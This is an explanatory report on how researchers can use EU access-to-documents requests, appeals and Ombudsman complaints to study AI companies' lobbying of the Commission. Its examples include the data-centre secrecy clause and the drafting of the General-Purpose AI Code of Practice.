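The strongest textual match concerns a 2024 Commission regulation on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, April 2026) reported that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had secured a clause that keeps information on individual data centres secret. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory, prints the companies' wording beside the Commission's, and the two are almost the same in both the clause and the recital that explains it.

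Microsoft had warned the Commission that NGOs could use access requests to obtain data on the energy use of particular sites. The Commission responded with the clause, which classifies all such information as confidential, even when someone requests it under Regulation 1049/2001. The directive underlying the clause had made publication the norm for all but the smallest data centres, with an exception for trade secrets.

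AlgorithmWatch describes the two papers as submissions to the Commission and does not explain how the researchers got them. The papers may have been replies to a public consultation, in which case this finding did not come from access requests. E&E News' *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers* reports that 35 MEPs asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete what they called "Microsoft's amendment". The Commission's April draft of a new regulation had largely kept it.

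### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Record of OpenAI's June 2022 meeting | The company raised a concern with officials | Whether they took it seriously |
| Demand | Google's July 2022 paper | What the company wanted, and when | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Matching outcome | Discrimination becomes an optional risk | The company got what it wanted | Why |
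| Copied text | The data-centre clause | Officials used the company's wording | Whether they would have written a similar rule anyway |
| Officials' internal requests | Irion's trade documents | Which changes one department sought, and its stated reasons | Whether those reasons decided the matter |

Copied text is strong evidence of influence only if the company wrote it first. Lobbyists also borrow from official drafts, so a researcher has to check the dates. The evidence is stronger in the data-centre case because the clause departs from the directive's preference for publication, and officials who were simply applying the directive would have had little reason to write it.

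The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers on discrimination shows that the two companies coordinated or took their text from a common source, such as a trade association. As far as the published evidence shows, the drafters of the Code copied no sentence from either paper. They moved an item from one list to another. This matched what the companies had asked for, but there are several possible explanations besides lobbying.

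One possible explanation for the change is pressure from governments. Google and Microsoft sent their papers to member states, whose representatives on the AI Board had to approve the Code. The lobbying worked indirectly if a government passed the demand on, but the papers may have made no difference if that government already wanted the change. The US government was also pressing the EU. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over the EU's treatment of American technology companies. The US Mission's letter against the Code, which Euronews (2025) covered, is a less likely explanation because it became public in late April, weeks after the third draft.

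The drafters may also have already agreed with the companies. They had put most risks to fundamental rights on the optional list in the second draft, before Google and Microsoft commented on it. They also had a legal argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. However, the Act's recital on systemic risks mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

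In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had made their changes after "a thorough review of the feedback received from stakeholders". The Commission told Carvalho that it held the feedback forms on the second draft. An access request for those forms could test the chairs' account by showing who asked to move discrimination. The case for corporate influence would be much stronger if only model providers did, but the company papers would be weaker evidence of influence if universities and public authorities had asked for the same change.

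Finally, the example may stand out because the lobbying succeeded. A source at an AI governance non-profit told the campaign groups that companies had also resisted external evaluation of their models, but the final Code requires independent external evaluation in many cases. An investigation that reports only the demands companies won will make them look more powerful than they are.

Google and Microsoft probably contributed to the change on discrimination, because their demand was specific and the drafters met it within months. The evidence does not show that the change would have failed without them.

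Company replies rarely help settle such questions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* collected responses to a Corporate Europe Observatory report. Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and six others rejected the claims, while Google and Meta did not respond. OpenAI's answer to Time was more useful to researchers than a general denial because it confirmed that the company had sent the paper and gave a reason.

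### A comparison with news coverage

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 "mechanisms of capture" through which companies exert influence, including lobbying, private meetings and the movement of officials into company jobs. It reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Outside public messaging, the most common type was companies disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws.

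Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers shared in a private forum, but in only 3% (about two) of the 75 that the team sampled from Reuters. The gap suggests how much the choice of articles affects the result. It also suggests why access requests are useful, since Reuters can report a lawsuit or a minister's new job from public information, but a position paper sent to an official usually stays out of the news unless somebody obtains it.

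Neither approach measures how much companies changed the rules. Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, and they count lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it worked. In their study, two people read each article separately and then discussed their differences, a safeguard the lobbying reports lack. At first, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Comparing a lobby paper with a law takes similar judgement, and a second reader might well have questioned the match between Google's "disproportionate effort" and the Commission's rule on abuse.

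## Refusals, delays and appeals

Veale and Carvalho mostly faced late replies and a limit on the number of documents. An applicant may also receive an outright refusal, a document with its main passages blacked out, or a reply that the Commission holds no such document.

### The grounds for refusal

Some exceptions in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 are absolute. If disclosure would harm international relations or a person's privacy, the institution must refuse, however much the public would gain from the document. Other exceptions, including those for commercial interests and ongoing decision-making, do not apply if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure".

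The European Commission's figures for 2025 show how often it used each exception, as a share of all the exceptions it invoked.

| Ground | Can a public interest override it? | First replies | Confirmatory decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | No | 54.6% | 42.8% |
| Commercial interests | Yes | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Yes | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| International relations | No | 5.6% | 4.2% |
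| Ongoing decision-making | Yes | 5.5% | 6.9% |

Personal data is the most common ground for refusal and often the least harmful to research. The Commission normally releases the names of senior officials, commissioners' advisers and the heads of companies and trade associations. To obtain other names, an applicant must show that they are needed for a purpose in the public interest. A researcher can therefore usually learn that Google met a commissioner's adviser, but perhaps not which of its lobbyists attended.

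The exception for commercial interests is a more serious obstacle to obtaining lobby papers. An institution cannot use it just because a document concerns a company. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, from March 2026, the institution must show that harm is reasonably foreseeable and not hypothetical, for instance because the document reveals business strategy or expertise. In that case the Ombudsman accepted the Commission's refusal to release a mining company's application for special EU status, because her staff read the file and found business plans throughout. The European Ombudsman's *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026) announced that she had found maladministration in a similar refusal in November 2026.

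Letters asking for a change in the law seldom contain secrets of this kind, but the Commission has used the exception to withhold them too. The Irish Times asked for correspondence that Meta, Google and Amazon had sent to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Roberto Viola, the top official in her department, refused in May 2025 because the letters contained the companies' positions and views. The newspaper appealed and received the letters a year after its request, according to its article *The European Commission does not want you to read this article*. They seem to contain little that a competitor could use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that "regulatory delays" had made Europeans wait for AI technology, and Google mentioned its data centre in Finland, Virkkunen's home country.

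The exception for ongoing decisions applies only if disclosure would "seriously undermine" the decision-making process. In October 2025 the General Court ruled on the Council's use of this exception for papers about two migration laws. According to a case note, *CJEU, 29 October 2025, De Capitani v. Council of the European Union*, the judges required specific reasons backed by evidence and rejected general claims that negotiations were sensitive. An applicant could cite this ruling if the Council withheld papers on the unfinished half of the Digital Omnibus.

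When the Commission consults a company about releasing its lobby paper, it must allow at least five working days for an answer and may not reveal who made the request. If the company does not reply, the Commission decides alone. Under its 2024 rules, the Commission defers more to national governments than to companies. If a government objects to releasing its own document, the Commission only has to check whether the government's reasons seem to fit an exception.

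### The trade department's AI Act documents

Irion's research had shown that the Commission's trade department, DG TRADE, sought changes to the draft AI Act. In April 2023 an NGO asked for everything the department had sent or received about the Act since April 2021. The Commission did not reply. The NGO filed a confirmatory application in June, again heard nothing, and complained to the Ombudsman in August. The Commission issued its first decision later that month.

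The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, which closed case 318/2024/TM, records what happened to the 14 documents the Commission identified:

| Commission's decision in August 2023 | Documents |
|---|---|
| Full release | 3 |
| Release with personal data removed | 7 |
| Release in part, with other passages withheld | 2 |
| Complete refusal | 2 |

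For the last four, the Commission relied on privacy and international relations. It was negotiating e-commerce rules at the World Trade Organization and digital trade rules with individual partners. It argued that releasing the documents would reveal its thinking on a sensitive issue to the other side and weaken its bargaining position. It also said it could not explain the danger in more detail without revealing the documents' contents.

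The NGO complained again in February 2024, arguing that the public should know whether the EU was putting trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking. That argument could not override the international relations exception, so the NGO could only dispute that disclosure would cause harm, without having seen the withheld passages.

The Ombudsman's staff could read the documents. When they met Commission officials about the case, the officials said they would release more because the AI Act had been through the legislature and some of the trade negotiations had ended. The NGO received wider access in September 2024, 17 months after its request, and said it was satisfied overall.

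The Ombudsman closed the case as settled that November and found "no manifest error" in the Commission's use of the exception. That test is lenient because institutions have wide discretion over international relations. The finding also seems to concern the passages still blacked out in 2024, so it does not show whether the original refusal was justified.

The documents were still useful for studying how the Act came about, but they arrived too late for anyone to use in the 2023 trilogues. The Commission's rules allow an applicant to request the same documents again once relevant circumstances have changed, so an applicant refused because of trade talks may want to note when those talks are likely to end.

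### Delays

In a broader inquiry, OI/2/2022/OAM, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission's delays in answering access requests were systemic and amounted to maladministration. In her March 2026 decision on the mining company, the Ombudsman wrote that the delays were continuing. The Commission had issued its confirmatory decision in that case almost four months late, after she had asked for one.

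Requests that involve a commissioner's cabinet can take even longer. In January 2024 somebody asked for a text message that the French president had sent to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen about the EU's trade talks with the South American bloc Mercosur. The Secretariat-General forwarded the request to her cabinet, which left it unanswered for 15 months and received no reminder.

The Commission replied that the applicant had left the request "dormant" by waiting so long to file a confirmatory application. In her June 2026 *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, the European Ombudsman rejected this argument because an institution must still answer after it misses a deadline. She found maladministration and recommended that the Commission monitor requests involving cabinets. Researchers on AI lobbying often need cabinet documents, since company executives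 meet commissioners and their advisers. They should file a confirmatory application as soon as the deadline passes, although the law does not require this.

In October 2026, media outlets and press freedom groups wrote to von der Leyen that the Commission had "severely delayed" their requests and that some documents arrived "so heavily redacted that they communicate no clear information". The letter appears in PEN International's *European Union* (2026).

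### Documents the Commission says it does not hold

Commission officials must register a document if it contains important information that is not short-lived, or if it may require action or follow-up. The 2024 rules exempt successive drafts and informal exchanges between staff. If no official registers a company's email, it is deleted after six months.

The Commission has also refused access to unregistered documents that still existed. One applicant asked for three early drafts of a law on construction products. The Commission found them in a team's internal folders but said it did not "hold" them, because they did not meet its criteria for registration. It told the European Ombudsman that the law had gone through more than 150 drafts and that disclosing every unapproved draft "would not be manageable". The Ombudsman found maladministration in her October 2025 *Decision on how the European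 Commission dealt with two requests*. She wrote that the Commission could start with its register, but that when somebody asked for specific documents it also had to search elsewhere and assess whatever it found.

Text messages are harder to recover. Matina Stevi, a New York Times journalist, asked in May 2022 for the messages von der Leyen exchanged with the head of Pfizer. The Commission replied that it had none. EU courts presume such a statement is true, but an applicant can rebut it with evidence that the documents exist and the institution holds them.

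The General Court (2025) annulled the refusal on 14 May 2025 in case T-36/23. According to Privacy International, both sides had publicly acknowledged the exchanges, and the judges held that the Commission could not "simply claim that the requested documents could not be found" but had to explain plausibly why it did not have them. An applicant looking for a company's messages to a commissioner could use similar evidence, such as an interview in which an executive mentions them.

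Winning the case did not produce the messages. In its *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, the European Commission promised a new decision with a more detailed explanation and said the Court had not questioned the Commission's registration policy.

The Mercosur message had also disappeared. The French president had sent it through the messaging app Signal, which was set to delete messages automatically on the Commission president's phone. The Commission would not say how long messages remained on the phone, citing security. The Ombudsman could not establish whether the message had disappeared before or after the request arrived.

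She suggested that the Commission preserve any document as soon as somebody requests it, and that it keep commissioners' messages with national leaders and ministers for a reasonable period. The second suggestion would not cover a message from a technology executive, which could still disappear before anyone knew to ask for it.

### The December 2024 rules and their presumptions

Institutions normally have to examine each document before refusing access to it. EU courts have allowed a general presumption of non-disclosure for some categories, such as files on mergers, state aid and fraud investigations. The laws governing those procedures give outsiders no access to the file, and the courts reasoned that people should not be able to use access requests to get around those laws.

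The Commission's December 2024 rules list such presumptions and require a refusal in the listed categories unless the applicant demonstrates an overriding public interest. The list includes procedures under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' market power, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Privacy International points out that no court had recognised a presumption for either law when the Commission adopted the rules, although an internal briefing note described the list as reflecting existing case law.

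The Commission adopted its revised rules on 4 December 2024, about three weeks after the hearing in the Pfizer case and five months before the judgment. The revision therefore can't have been a response to the judgment, as Privacy International suggests it was in one passage, though the Commission may have been preparing for a defeat.

Other parts of the list affect research on lawmaking more directly. It covers opinions of the Commission's Legal Service, which could show whether lawyers objected to a change that companies wanted. The rules also provide for publishing impact assessments only when the Commission adopts a proposal. In its *Request for internal review under Title IV of the Aarhus Regulation*, ClientEarth argues that the Court of Justice found this practice unlawful in 2018.

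### The dispute over X's risk report

A journalist's request for a report by the social media platform X tested the presumption for DSA files. The DSA requires the largest platforms to carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they create, send the results to the Commission and later publish a version from which they may remove confidential information. The journalist asked for X's first report in September 2023, two weeks after the Commission received it. The Commission refused, opened an investigation into X that December, and confirmed its refusal in June 2024, citing a general presumption.

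In its November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to examine the report itself, including the parts that X had removed from the version it published in November 2024. The Commission refused. It compared DSA investigations to competition cases, in which only the parties have a right to see the file. It also argued that early release could deprive X of its right to remove confidential information and that, if X did not answer a consultation, officials would have to judge sensitive material themselves.

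The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed her finding of maladministration in May 2026. She reasoned that a platform cannot expect complete secrecy for a report it has to publish, and that the Commission can protect confidential passages by consulting the platform. If the risk that a company might not reply justified refusal, no institution could ever release a document written by someone else. She also rejected the Commission's claim that the interest in scrutinising platforms is private, citing the dangers that platforms can pose to fundamental rights and the rapid development of AI tools.

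The list of presumptions does not mention the AI Act, but it includes "comparable administrative procedures", and the Commission might argue that its enforcement of the rules for GPAI providers is such a procedure. It can demand information from providers and fine them, as it can under the DSA, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. The Ombudsman's strongest argument in the X case would also be weaker here, because the AI Act does not require providers to publish the safety reports they send to the AI Office.

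This matters less for research on how the rules were made. Lobby papers about the drafting of the AI Act or the Code of Practice do not belong to an enforcement file just because the company that wrote them is now subject to the rules. It is harder to say whether a letter about how the AI Office should treat that company's own model would belong to one.

### How the Commission defends its record

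A Commission spokesman told The Irish Times that the Commission received about 700 access requests a year and released documents in nearly 80% of cases. The figure of 700 is far too low for initial applications but close to the number of confirmatory applications in 2025. The 80% roughly matches the official figure for first replies that year (77.2%), but only if partial releases are included.

In its report on 2025, the Commission also stresses that the Ombudsman found maladministration in "eight cases only", out of 104 she closed. This number understates the problems. If the Commission releases documents during an inquiry, the Ombudsman may close the case as settled, as she did with the trade documents. She also does not necessarily investigate the reasons for each new delay, because she has already found the delays to be systemic.

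The workload argument is stronger. Searching for every draft of a law would take time that officials could spend on other requests, and the cabinet team that overlooked the Mercosur request also handled much other correspondence. But a shortage of staff does not explain why the Commission declined to assess the three drafts requested in the construction case, since it had already found them.

### Ombudsman or court

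After a final refusal, an applicant has to weigh the Ombudsman's lower cost against the Court's power to annul the decision.

| | European Ombudsman | General Court |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free, with no need for a lawyer | No court fee, but the applicant needs a lawyer and usually pays the other side's costs after losing |
| Time limit | Two years | Two months, plus ten days |
| Duration | 9 months for the trade documents; almost 20 for X's report | Over 2 years for the Pfizer messages; over 4 for the pesticide documents described below |
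| Effect | The Commission may release more | The Commission must replace an annulled decision |

The pesticide case shows how slow a successful lawsuit can be. ClientEarth asked for the documents in December 2020, and the Commission confirmed its refusal in July 2021. The General Court held its hearing four years later. It ruled in ClientEarth's favour in March 2026, as Eccles and Brzeziński reported in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (2026).

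Applicants who get a judgment often win. The General Court gave six judgments on access to Commission documents in 2025 and annulled at least part of the Commission's decision in five. Applicants probably sue only when they have a strong case, so this does not mean that five in six refusals are unlawful.

The Ombudsman's main advantage is that her staff can read the withheld documents and press the Commission to reconsider. The Commission can still ignore her, as it did over four documents about its meetings with Thorn, which develops tools to detect child sexual abuse material, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request*. Thorn's tools were relevant to a law the Commission was drafting, so the case closely resembles a request about AI lobbying.

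An applicant usually cannot complain to the Ombudsman first and then sue over the same refusal, because a complaint does not pause the two-month deadline for going to court. The Ombudsman also cannot investigate facts that are already before a court. For a single lobby paper, the Ombudsman is normally the better choice. A lawsuit makes more sense for an organisation that has a legal budget and wants to change how the Commission treats a whole category of documents.

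### Challenges to the current rules

Two such lawsuits challenge the December 2024 rules themselves. Access Info Europe announced one, case T-146/25, in *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission’s new access to documents rules* (2025). It brought the case with Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, and Päivi Leino-Sandberg. ClientEarth brought the other, case T-641/25. The Ombudsman has said she will not take a position on the rules themselves until the Court decides, though she continues to check individual refusals against the 2001 regulation. In June 2026 she noted that the legal challenge was still pending.

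She also told a Council working party on 2 October 2026 that the 2001 regulation needed an overhaul for the digital age, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* (2026). Parliament had asked for a revision in March, but only the Commission can formally propose one.

A victory in court might not end the use of presumptions for technology companies' files. The Commission relied on one to refuse access to X's report in June 2024, six months before the new rules existed, and could make the same argument again without them.
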